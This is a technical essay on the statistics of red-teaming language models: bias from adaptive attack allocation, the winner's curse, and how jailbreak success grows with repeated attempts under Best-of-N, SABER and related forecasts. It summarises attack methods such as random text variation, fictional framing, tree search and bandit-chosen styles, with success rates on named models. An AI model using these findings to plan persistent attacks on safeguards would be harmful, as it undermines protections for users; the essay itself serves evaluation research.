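One might expect favouring successful attacks to inflate their averages. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that it does the reverse. In their model, each attempt with attack k is an independent draw from a fixed distribution with mean μₖ, and the campaign ends after a number of attempts set in advance. If the allocation rule meets two conditions, the expected average of every attack is at most its true mean:

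E[average of attack k] ≤ μₖ for every k

The two are equal only if the number of attempts that attack k receives does not depend on its own results. The conditions are:

- *Exploit*: suppose the rule would pick attack k next. It would still pick k if k's average so far were higher, with the same number of attempts on k and the same results for every other attack.
- *Independence of Irrelevant Options*: when the rule does not pick attack k, the results from k have no influence on which of the other attacks it picks.

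With only two attacks, the Exploit condition is enough. Greedy, ε-greedy and the UCB rule that the paper analyses meet both conditions. The paper also extends the result to Thompson sampling.

This happens because later attempts correct the overestimates but leave many of the underestimates in place. An attack that starts with lucky successes gets many more attempts, which pull its average back towards the true value. An attack that starts with unlucky failures gets few or no further attempts, so its average stays too low.

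In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias was as large as the differences testers would want to detect. Two arms had true means of 1.00 and 0.75, and individual results had a standard deviation of 1. After 16 rounds, the bias was −0.32 under the greedy rule, −0.29 under UCB and −0.25 under ε-greedy. Under the greedy rule, it was still −0.20 after 1,000 rounds, because an arm that starts badly may never be tried again. Under ε-greedy, it was close to zero in long runs, because neglected arms were still sampled at random.

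The theorem is about averages over repeated campaigns, so a single campaign can still overstate an attack's success rate. When Nie and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on five arms 10,000 times, at least three of the five arms' averages were too low in 67% of runs, but all five were too low in only 7%.

Red-team campaigns don't always meet the conditions. If a role-play attack fails and the tester then avoids similar attacks, its results influence the choice among the others, which breaks the second condition. Contextual rules can also distort an attack's recorded success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time on half of the objectives and never on the rest, so its true average is 20%. A contextual rule that learns to use it only where it works will record a rate close to 40%. Dropping broken objectives, as in the earlier examples, lowers the recorded rate for attacks that come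 late in the order.

### The three-attempt case

The smallest example has two attacks, A and B, each with a 0.5 probability of success. Testers try each once, then use a third attempt on whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie. Each of the four possible results of the first two attempts has probability 1/4. The table gives the expected averages after the third attempt.

| First two attempts | Average of A | Average of B | Higher of the two |
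|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B fails | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A fails, B succeeds | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both succeed | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Both fail | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Expected value | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

In the first row, the third attempt goes to A and brings its average to either 1 or 0.5, so the expected value is 0.75. B stays at 0 because it is not tried again. When both attacks succeed, the coin decides which one gets the third attempt. That attack's expected average falls to 0.75, while the other's stays at 1. Each attack is equally likely to be chosen, so the expected average for each is 0.875.

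Each attack's average is therefore 6.25 percentage points too low in expectation, but the higher of the two averages is 18.75 points too high. The lower has an expected value of 0.1875. A table that ranked the attacks would show an expected gap of 50 points between two equally good attacks.

The pooled rate is unbiased here because each of the three attempts has a 0.5 chance of success, whichever attack the testers use. Wald's identity still holds for each attack separately, as Shin and colleagues show. Attack A has an expected 0.75 successes in an expected 1.5 attempts, so dividing its total successes by its total attempts over many repeated campaigns would give 0.5. Calculating A's success rate in each campaign and then averaging those rates would give 0.4375.

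When the attacks differ in strength, the bias can depend on a detail as small as the tie rule. Nie and colleagues give exact formulas for a version in which ties always go to attack 1:

bias of attack 1 = −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

bias of attack 2 = −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

With the earlier success rates of 20% and 2%, if ties go to the stronger attack, the expected averages are 19.8% for the stronger attack and 1.2% for the weaker one. If ties go to the weaker attack, they are 12.2% and 1.8%. Most campaigns begin with two failures, and the tie rule then determines which attack is tried again and which stays at an average of zero.

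### Sampling, stopping and choosing

The theorem of Nie and colleagues applies to an attack named in advance and a campaign of fixed length. Shin and colleagues call the title of that paper misleading for practitioners, who often stop when they like the results and then report whichever attack did best. They separate three kinds of decision and define an "optimistic" version of each:

- Sampling is optimistic if a better result for an attack leads to more attempts with it, or at least no fewer.
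- Stopping is optimistic if a better result ends the campaign sooner, or at least no later.
- Choosing is optimistic if a better result makes testers more likely to report that attack, or at least no less likely.

Optimistic sampling biases an attack's average downwards. Optimistic stopping biases it upwards, as in the earlier case of first-success stopping, and so does optimistic choosing. Each conclusion assumes that the other two decisions do not depend on the results so far.

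When testers do all three, the net bias can go either way. Shin and colleagues give a condition that sometimes determines its direction. For each attack, define a number that equals 1/N if testers report that attack after N attempts, and 0 if they report a different one. The reported average is too high in expectation if improving any single result of that attack can raise this number but never lower it, and too low if improving a result can lower the number but never raise it. If improvements can do both, the theorem does not determine the direction.

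The condition gives an answer for lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm. It favours promising arms, stops once one arm has received more than a set multiple of the attempts given to all the others combined, and reports that arm. Favouring promising arms pulls the reported average down, while the stopping rule and the choice of arm push it up. Shin and colleagues prove that the average is always too high in expectation. When the eventual winner gets good results, its rivals receive fewer attempts, so the winner needs fewer attempts of its own to reach the threshold. In their simulations, the bias was larger when the best arm was further ahead, because the algorithm then stopped sooner.

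For red-team reports, these results imply the following.

| What the report gives | How testers ran the campaign | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of an attack named in advance | Favoured successful attacks, fixed length | Too low |
| Average of an attack named in advance | Fixed allocation, stopped when it did well | Too high |
| Average of the best-scoring attack | Fixed allocation, fixed length | Too high |
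| Average of the best-scoring attack | Favoured successful attacks, stopped when one did well | Depends on the rules; too high for lil'UCB |

The three-attempt case combines optimistic sampling with optimistic choosing. If a coin flip always decided which attack got the third attempt, then in expectation each attack's average would be 0.5 and the higher of the two averages would be 0.75. Favouring the leader lowers these figures to 0.4375 and 0.6875, which in this case offsets a quarter of the error from reporting the winner.

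### Reporting the best attack

Overestimating an option because it came out on top is called the *winner's curse*. It occurs even without adaptive allocation. Suppose testers try ten attacks 50 times each, and all ten have a true success rate of 10%. The best of the ten will show a rate of about 17% on average, so reporting that figure for the "most effective attack" would overstate its true rate by about seven percentage points. With 500 attempts per attack, the best would still show about 12%.

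*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines the same error in public leaderboards of language models, where the top-ranked model's score tends to exceed its true performance. The error comes from sampling noise, so keeping the test questions private does not remove it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of reporting a system's score after tuning it on a benchmark, and finds that reporting the winning version's own score consistently overstates performance across 11 open-weight models.

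The error is much smaller when the test set has more items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly generate new candidates and select among them by their scores on a small test set. It compares each system's apparent gain on that set after 19 generations with its gain on 300 items not used in the selection. On average, the apparent gain was too high by 10.8 points with 16 items in the selection set, 6.1 points with 64, and 1.8 points with 256. An automated red-teamer that keeps rewriting its attacks and saving the best one runs the same kind of loop, so its success rate on the objectives that guided the search can be too high for the same reason.

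The usual remedy is to choose the attack on one set of requests and measure it on another. This removes the bias from the reported figure, but it doesn't make a poorly chosen attack any better. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case with 70 known attacks and a Llama model. The researchers searched for an order of practice requests that would mislead an attacker who tried every attack on the first few and kept the best. The attack chosen this way succeeded on only 5.1% of new requests. Thompson sampling, which went through all the practice requests in the same order, reached 67.2%.

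### What automated systems report

Many recent red-teaming systems learn which attacks to use, and their success rates can be measured during learning or after it. Zymet and colleagues report rates of 56.7% and 45.0% for their aggressive learner, pooled over a period in which it was still improving. These rates average poor early choices with better later ones, so a longer campaign against the same model would probably give a higher figure. The same paper reports rates of 100% for Mistral-7B and 93.4% for Llama-3-70B after the learner had finished training on other requests. These rates measure success within 150 attempts on 400 objectives from the HarmBench benchmark.

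*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit to choose among ten attack styles, such as slang or role play, each with its own specially trained prompt writer. The bandit learns during the test, so its first attempt on a new objective already draws on results from earlier ones. Testing the same model on a longer list of objectives would give the bandit more time to find the best style. On Llama-3.1-8B, before the prompt writers were specially trained, the first-attempt success rate was 38.5% with styles chosen evenly and 50.9% with the bandit. After the training, the rates were 55.8% and 58.7%.

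How often a bandit selects an attack style reflects the allocation rule and early luck as well as the model's weaknesses. Ziakas and colleagues also treat the most-selected styles as the model's weak points, but when they ran two bandit rules, UCB and ε-greedy, on the same four models, the most-used style differed between the rules on three of them. Against GPT-4o, ε-greedy used slang for 45.8% of attempts, while UCB used it for 7.3% and used historical scenarios most often. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, ε-greedy used uncommon dialects for 71.3% of attempts and UCB for 10.3%.

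Other systems keep a written memory instead of a bandit's numerical scores. *ASPIRE* (2026) stores lessons about when to repeat a strategy and when to abandon one that has stopped working. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an attacker that shares what it learns across the objectives in a dataset. The attacker's result on the fiftieth objective can therefore depend on the previous forty-nine, so a confidence interval calculated as if the results were independent may be too narrow.

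Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RedEvoAgent*, describe a further danger, "self-reinforcing tool-selection bias". An attacking agent has favourite tools, so these appear in many successful runs even when another tool produced the success. If the system learns from how often tools appear, it will use the favourites more, and they will appear in even more successful runs. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues first measure each tool on its own over the same training cases, which gives averages free of the allocation bias. When several tools contribute to a run, the researchers credit the one used just before the successful attempt. They accept a revised strategy only if it does better on a separate validation set, and they score the final strategy once on held-out test cases. That score estimates how often a finished attacker succeeds on new cases, excluding the errors it made while learning.

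### The attacker who also learns

Unequal mixes are defensible because real attackers also concentrate on what works, so a fixed mix may understate the danger. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Shukla and colleagues found that an attack that was among the best across all 15 of their models succeeded only 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling found more effective ones and reached 49%.

The reply supports using one target quantity, the success rate of a specified attacker who learns. Chouldechova and colleagues make attack conditions part of the target quantity. For an attacker who learns, those conditions must include the available attacks, the attacker's starting knowledge, the rule for choosing attacks, and the number of attempts allowed for learning. Two models can then be compared even if they receive very different mixes of attacks, because both faced the same attacker.

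In the example with success rates of 20% and 2%, an attacker who knows which family is better succeeds on 20% of attempts against either model. One who doesn't know and divides attempts equally succeeds on 11%. The pooled rates of 16.4% and 5.6% match neither. If different allocation rules produced them, they describe two different attackers. If the same rule produced both, the difference is due to chance, and the averages would converge if the campaigns were repeated. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* gives an idea of how large chance differences can be. It reports runs of Thompson sampling on the same requests in five different orders, in which the rate of success within five attempts varied by 8 percentage points for one defence.

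Shukla and colleagues test a "transfer attack", in which a bandit learns on 9,036 practice requests, then stops learning and makes one attempt on each of 1,239 new ones. The resulting rate estimates how well the learned policy works, free of the winner's curse. But the rate rose with the number of practice requests, and most of the bandit algorithms did much worse when they started on the test requests with no practice.

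The attacker's starting knowledge matters just as much. When Zymet and colleagues trained their aggressive learner on Mistral-7B and used it unchanged on Llama-3-70B, it succeeded on 25.4% of attempts. Random pairing succeeded on 8.8%, and a learner trained on Llama-3-70B itself succeeded on 45.0%. All three are valid success rates for the same model, each against a different attacker.

A capable learning attacker may also be bad at telling models apart, because it may break nearly all of them. The procedure in Kaur's earlier example breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so five independent campaigns that all fail provide about 15.9 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If the procedure broke 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failures would provide only 2.9 bits.

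The reply does not justify relying on the table of averages for each attack. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so it doesn't need accurate estimates for the ones it abandoned. But a developer deciding which weakness to repair first does need them. A campaign that favoured the leading attack will tend to make the abandoned ones look weaker than they are, unless the developer corrects for the allocation, for example by weighting each result according to how likely the rule was to choose that attack.

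## Measured growth of attack success with the number of attempts

The number of attempts an attacker makes can affect which of two models is safer, so it matters how quickly ASR@N grows on real models. Most measurements of this growth use repeated random variation.

### The Best-of-N experiment

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent each model randomly altered versions of requests for 159 HarmBench objectives. They made up to 10,000 attempts per objective and moved on to the next when a grader reported a success. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, a single unaltered request succeeded for 0.6% of objectives. Randomly altered requests succeeded for 41% of objectives within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

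| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

Hughes and colleagues fitted each curve with a power law:

−log ASR@N = aN^(−b)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log ASR is 0.89 at 100 attempts, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves it. A power law predicts this constant ratio. When the researchers fitted the law to 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000, the forecasts for text requests were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

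### Curves from stopped runs

When every objective has the same cap on attempts, testers can compute ASR@N exactly by counting the objectives with at least one successful attack by attempt N. Hughes and colleagues instead wanted an average over many possible runs, so they resampled. For each objective, they drew the recorded results in random order, without replacement, until they drew a success.

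Randomly reordering the attempts in runs that stopped at their first success raises ASR@N at every N below the cap. A run that broke on attempt T contains T − 1 failures and one success, and reordering is equally likely to put the success in any of the T positions. If N is smaller than T, the real run had not broken by attempt N, but the reordered run breaks by then with probability N/T. Objectives that broke by attempt N count in full either way. For a single objective with a success probability of p = 0.01 per attempt, the true chance of a break within 10 attempts is 9.6%, but the resampled figure averages 27%.

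The error is smaller across a whole set of objectives. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of attempts needed was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If attacks succeeded on 78% of objectives, and the attempts needed were spread exactly evenly on that scale between 1 and 10,000, a direct count would give an ASR@100 of 39% and resampling would give 47%. The published 41% may therefore be several points too high. The published 78% is unaffected because it was measured at the 10,000-attempt cap, where resampling and counting agree.

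Resampling also treats an objective that never broke as having no chance of breaking. This leaves the figure at the cap accurate but distorts the curve just below it. As N approaches the cap, few later successes remain for resampling to move earlier, so the resampled curve levels off even if the true one is still climbing. Because the curve is too high early on and too flat at the end, a line fitted to it tends to forecast too little success beyond the cap. The forecasts were too low for the models that attackers eventually broke most often, and Hughes and colleagues gave the zero-chance assumption as one reason.

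In an appendix, the researchers try to correct for this by assigning each broken objective a success probability of 1/T, which is too high on average, as follows from the theory of first-success stopping. Each unbroken objective gets a random probability between the smallest of those values and about 1/32 of it. They tuned that range on a separate run against GPT-4o mini, so it is a guess for any other model.

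The assigned probabilities look too high. If the last success in a 1,000-attempt run came on attempt 1,000, they imply that about 75% of the surviving objectives would break by attempt 10,000. Based on the figures in the table, the actual share was about 56% for GPT-4o, 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Overestimating these probabilities can still improve a forecast that was too low. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the repair cut the forecast error for text from 3.3 points to 0.9, but for requests presented as images it made the forecasts too high by 32 points on the same model and by 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

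The researchers read every response that the grader had flagged and reclassified the false positives as failures, but they had already stopped testing those objectives. Further attempts would probably have succeeded on some of them, so this choice also lowers the final attack success rates.

### Repeating a successful input

Hughes and colleagues report that when they resubmitted a successful input, it worked again only about 20% of the time overall. The averages were 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio.

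If every variation of a request had the same 1% chance of success, a variation that worked once would work again 1% of the time. If the model's response depended only on the input, a variation that worked once would work every time. A repeat success rate of 20% means that some variations are better than others, but that luck also played a large part in the original success. For example, 5% of variations might have a 20% chance each and the rest none. A new variation would then succeed 1% of the time, and one that had already succeeded would succeed again 20% of the time.

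Saved successful attacks are therefore a poor test of a new safeguard. All of them succeeded when recorded, but only around 20% would succeed when replayed, even if the safeguard did nothing.

If an attacker sends a fresh variation each time, ASR@N depends only on each request's average chance of success across variations. Varying the text also raised that chance. On the three models the researchers compared, repeating the unaltered text 500 times gave success rates 3.5 to 22 times lower than varying it.

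### Why averaging produces a power law

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k attempts on an objective fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. At p = 0.1, it is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential pattern for individual objectives in the Best-of-N data and for individual problems in a set of 128 mathematics problems. But when averaged over objectives, the same data followed a much slower power law.

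The explanation lies in the objectives with success probabilities close to zero. Suppose that near zero the density of objectives with success probability p is Cp^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the average share of objectives still unbroken after k attempts is approximately

∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which is just a constant here. After k attempts, most objectives with p well above 1/k have broken and most of those well below 1/k have not. The share of objectives below 1/k shrinks as k^(−b), and the unbroken share shrinks with it.

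In the simplest case, the objectives' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b = 1. The average unbroken share after k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. Each objective's chance of remaining unbroken still falls exponentially, but the average falls more and more slowly because the objectives that remain are increasingly the hard ones. The same selection effect made model A's success rate fall in the earlier example.

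Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data. Attacks on it succeeded for every objective before the cap, so it had no large group of nearly unbreakable objectives, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

Hughes and colleagues provide separate evidence that objectives differ in difficulty. They ranked objectives by the number of attempts needed, and the rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Repeated runs on GPT-4o mini gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86.

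The exponent b depends on the set of objectives as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, which may help produce the power law. A benchmark without very hard requests would give a steeper curve on the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that "independent attempts" is not fully correct for the Best-of-N data, because testers stopped at the first success and sent attempts in batches of 60.

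### SABER's forecast

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method based on this explanation, called SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk). The method assumes that success probabilities across objectives follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The distribution's average, α/(α + β), is the success rate on the first attempt.

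Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives an exact formula and an approximation for large N:

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

The unbroken share is thus nearly proportional to N^(−α). Hughes and colleagues fitted −log ASR instead of the unbroken share, but the two are almost equal when ASR is close to 1. A small α means that many objectives are nearly unbreakable and that ASR grows slowly with more attempts. Ten times as many attempts divide the unbroken share by only 1.4 when α = 0.16, but by almost 10 when α = 0.99.

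To use the method, testers make n attempts on every objective and estimate α and β from the number of successes on each. Simply putting both estimates into the formula gives one forecast. Feng and colleagues usually got better results from an "anchored" estimator, which needs only α and the measured ASR@n. Dividing the approximation at N by the approximation at n cancels the constant and leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

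Random text variation against GPT-4.1 mini provides an example. The measured ASR@200 was 83.3%, and the fitted α was 0.37. To forecast ASR@1,000:

(200/1,000)^0.37 = 0.551

1 − 0.167 × 0.551 = 0.908

The forecast is 90.8%, and the measured value was 92.6%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench objectives that Hughes and colleagues had used, in all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two graders. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per objective without stopping at a success, which avoids the problems of the Best-of-N logs. They then sampled 100 of the recorded attempts per objective to predict ASR@1,000. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline.

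The baseline treats each objective's observed success rate as its true probability. If an objective has p = 0.002, the chance of a break within 1,000 attempts is 86%. But 100 attempts will produce no successes 82% of the time, and the baseline then predicts that the objective will never break. In the other 18% of cases it predicts a nearly certain break, so its average prediction is about 18%. SABER avoids this error by using results from the whole set of objectives to estimate how many of those with no observed successes have a small but nonzero success probability.

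Some of SABER's accuracy comes from easy cases. In five of the twelve combinations, the true ASR@1,000 was above 98%, so any forecast near 100% would have been close. SABER was also more accurate than the baseline in the other seven, with an average error of 2.3 points against 17.2. SABER's largest error was 6 points. Its forecast was too low in nine combinations and too high in two.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the Beta distribution fitted the data, and nine of the twelve combinations passed at the usual 5% level. A Beta distribution implies that every objective will eventually break, since none has a success probability of exactly zero. They offer an extension in which a share π of objectives is unbreakable and ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. Testers can hardly distinguish an unbreakable objective from one with p = 0.0001 in a hundred attempts, so when they forecast from small budgets,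 the size of π is largely an assumption.

The 1.66-point error applies to forecasts for the same 159 objectives on which testers made the first 100 attempts. A forecast for a wider population of harmful requests would also have sampling error because the benchmark is small. Feng and colleagues tested one harder case, and the errors grew when the number of attempts varied between objectives. They set those numbers at random, whereas in an adaptive campaign the number of attempts depends on the results. Fitting the Beta model to runs that stopped at a success requires a different calculation.

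### Rankings of attacks that cross

SABER's fits also show that the ranking of attacks can depend on N. The table covers three attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, all scored by the same grader. The first-attempt rates are α/(α + β) from the fitted distributions, and the other two rates are measured.

| Attack | α | β | ASR@1 (fitted) | ASR@200 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to write suffixes | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 66.9% | 75.2% |
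| Model trained to rewrite requests | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 98.8% | 99.97% |
| Random text variation | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 83.3% | 92.6% |

The suffix writer is the strongest attack on a single attempt and the weakest at 200. It works often on some objectives and almost never on many others, which gives it a small α. Random variation starts lower, but there are fewer objectives on which it almost never works, and it had overtaken the suffix writer by 15 attempts. The ASR@N curves of the hypothetical models A and B crossed for the same reason. A developer who ranked attacks by ASR@1 would prioritize the one that is least dangerous when an attacker is persistent.

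### The dispute over the shape of the curve

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) challenges the power law, arguing that the exponent keeps rising as attempts accumulate instead of staying constant. Its model draws on the physics of glassy materials, but for ASR@N it amounts to replacing the Beta distribution of success probabilities with an approximately *log-normal* one, in which the logarithms of the probabilities follow a bell curve. Fewer objectives then have success probabilities extremely close to zero, so the attacker needs fewer attempts to succeed on the last remaining objectives.

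For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models Biroli tested, the paper's formula and fitted values give an exponent of about 0.2 at 10 attempts, 0.5 at 100, 1.0 at 1,000 and 1.5 at 10,000. A Beta distribution's exponent also rises at first, but it levels off at α.

The two accounts can look similar over a short range of attempts but differ greatly over a long one. By the same formula, 37% of objectives remain unbroken after 100 attempts and 0.4% after 10,000. A power law that kept the exponent from attempt 100 would leave 3.7% unbroken after 10,000. The ASRs differ only slightly, at 96.3% for the power law and 99.6% for the formula, but in a set of 400 objectives the power law would leave about 15 unbroken and the formula about 2.

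Biroli tested these predictions on 400 harmful prompts, fitting each law to at most 100 variations per prompt and forecasting up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal law's forecast of the share of prompts still unbroken was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta distribution. The log-normal law also did better with a stricter grader and on prompts left out of the fit.

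The paper also offers an explanation for Halder and colleagues' finding that the power law eventually gives way to a much faster, exponential fall. In any finite set of objectives, one is the hardest. Once the others have almost certainly been broken, the average unbroken share depends only on that objective, whose chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. When Biroli drew smaller subsets of prompts, the exponential fall began earlier, as this explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, the exponential fall results from the benchmark's size and is little evidence about the model.

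Biroli's evidence is limited to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker could not do, though a smaller test with altered characters gave similar results. The main grader often flagged harmless responses. In a human audit, only 14% of the responses it flagged on one model were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter grader. On the smaller Qwen model, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 variations. They diverged only when the share of prompts still unbroken was below 0.1%, which is less than one prompt in 400.

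The earlier experiments favour Biroli's view somewhat but don't settle the question. A fixed exponent that is too small for large N would make forecasts too low, and most of SABER's forecasts were too low. A constant exponent would also make the unbroken share shrink by the same factor between 100 and 1,000 attempts as between 1,000 and 10,000. In the Best-of-N data, that factor rose from 1.58 to 1.70 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 1.98 to 2.26 for GPT-4o, and from 1.26 to 1.40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But resampling distorted those figures, and a Beta distribution can produce a similar rise before its exponent settles.

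Deciding between the two laws would require thousands of objectives from one population. More attempts on the same few hundred would not be enough, because the hardest objective would soon dominate the average. If one law predicts that 0.1% of objectives will survive 10,000 attempts and the other predicts 0.2%, the expected numbers of survivors are 0.4 and 0.8 in a set of 400, but 10 and 20 in a set of 10,000. Researchers could fit both laws to the first 100 attempts, publish the forecasts, and then continue to a common cap of 10,000 or more. To save effort, they could stop on each objective at its first confirmed success.

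The choice of law matters less for forecasts over a tenfold range. In the Qwen example, keeping the exponent from attempt 100 gives an ASR@1,000 of 88%, while the log-normal law gives 93%. The choice matters much more to a developer who wants to know whether one objective in thirty or one in three hundred will survive a very persistent attacker.

### Attackers who change their approach

All of these laws assume that attempts on an objective are independent and equally likely to succeed. For this reason, Biroli excludes attacks that build on earlier responses. A person who reads each refusal and changes tactics also breaks the assumption.

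Three hypothetical attackers each have a 5% chance of achieving an objective on the first attempt. The first makes independent attempts and has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20. The second learns from refusals, so its chance rises by one percentage point with each attempt, and it has a 96% chance of succeeding within 20. The third tries its best idea first, and each later idea is half as likely to work as the one before, so its overall chance stays below 10% however many attempts it makes. A first-attempt rate is therefore almost useless for predicting ASR@20 unless one also knows how the attacker's chance changes from one attempt to the next.

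Fitting a curve to a human campaign doesn't solve the problem, because the success rate per attempt can fall for different reasons. The easy objectives may have broken first, as on model A, or the testers may have run out of good ideas. Both would bend ASR@N in the same way but lead to different forecasts for a new team with fresh ideas. Running several independent campaigns against the same objectives would help separate the two explanations. If the new teams quickly broke objectives that the first team could not, the first team had probably run out of ideas.

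Random-variation curves provide a lower limit on the danger from a capable attacker. Anyone who can send 10,000 automated attempts can do at least as well as random variation did, unless the provider detects and blocks them. The actual danger may be well above this limit. When Hughes and colleagues added a fixed opening passage to each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random variation reached a 74% success rate with about one twenty-eighth as many attempts as it needed without the passage.

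The independence assumption can also hold between whole campaigns. If separate teams each start from scratch and do not share what they learn, their campaigns can be independent even though the attempts within each one are not. Each campaign then counts as one attempt, and ASR@N becomes the share of objectives that at least one of N teams breaks. SABER's method could in principle forecast this share, but it would need several complete campaigns on every objective, all run by teams of similar skill.

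## Experiments that change the budget or the grader

When two ASR@N curves cross, which attack or model looks worse depends on the number of attempts. Published comparisons often use a different cap, retry rule and grader for each attack. Several groups have repeated such comparisons with most of the set-up held fixed, which helps show how much of a reported difference came from the budget or the grader.

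### Giving the baseline as many attempts

The earlier comparison of 89% with 31% was between the best of 392 responses and a single response. The newer attack, by Huang and colleagues, left each request unchanged and varied the model's decoding settings, such as its temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues reran it on two Llama 2 models to find out whether the settings or the repeated attempts accounted for the difference. They used the same 100 objectives and drew 49 responses to each objective under each of 49 settings.

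The single-response success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but success within 49 responses rose with temperature because more objectives had a small chance of breaking instead of almost none. Raising an objective's success probability from zero to 2% adds little to the single-response rate, but it gives the objective a 63% chance of breaking within 49 attempts.

For a second rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues used 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 attacks on eight models. Chu's group had made about 50 attempts per objective with each attack, but only one with the baseline of unaltered requests. On Llama 2 7B, they reported a success rate of 31% for the baseline and 88% for the best attack, with most attacks below 60%. When Chouldechova's group gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts each at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%.

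The 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable because the group could not use the same grader. The temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and many of the 160 requests are hardly harmful. Even so, the rerun shows that comparison with a one-attempt baseline can make almost any repeated attack look better than it is.

### Attack rankings under changed budgets

Nguyen and colleagues varied the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using 50 objectives and the same grader throughout. One attack, DeepInception, places the request in a fictional scenario, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request.

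| Attack | Original budget | ASR | Revised budget | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points under the original budgets and trailed by 50 under the revised ones. DeepInception gained from simple repetition. If all 50 objectives had a 32% chance of breaking on each response, five responses would break about 85% of them. In fact 66% broke, so the objectives probably differed in difficulty.

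The fall in the rewriting attack is harder to interpret because the revision cut both the number of responses and the number of starting points. Each rewritten request builds on the last, so five short searches try different requests from those a single search would try. If a single search succeeds 16% of the time and all objectives are equally hard, at least one of five independent searches would succeed 58% of the time, close to the original 64%. The loss of restarts could therefore explain most of the fall, but the experiment can't confirm this. Nguyen and colleagues say they tested only the combined change, and they did not repeat the whole experiment to measure variation between runs.

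*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 existing attacks the same budget of up to 100 calls per objective, counting each response from the target model as one call. Each attack stopped at its first success on an objective. Attacks built on a fixed set of templates stopped earlier if they ran out. Because the other attacks shared the same cap, one set of runs gives a valid ASR@N for every N up to 100, as explained earlier for first-success stopping.

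The ranking of two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, tested with 200 HarmBench objectives, depended on the number of calls. One was TAP, in which an attacker model explores a tree of candidate attacks and prunes the weak ones. The other was the random variation used in the Best-of-N experiment.

| Attack | ASR@5 | ASR@100 | Average calls used |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Random variation | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

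The lead at five calls is 34 objectives, too many to attribute to chance. At 100 calls the lead has reversed, but it is only nine objectives. If the two runs were independent samples, two equally effective attacks would show a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The evidence that the random-variation attack caught up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it ended up ahead.

TAP ranks first by pooled rate (5.6%, against 3.5% for random variation) but second by ASR@100 on the same runs. It breaks many objectives early and so makes fewer attempts in total.

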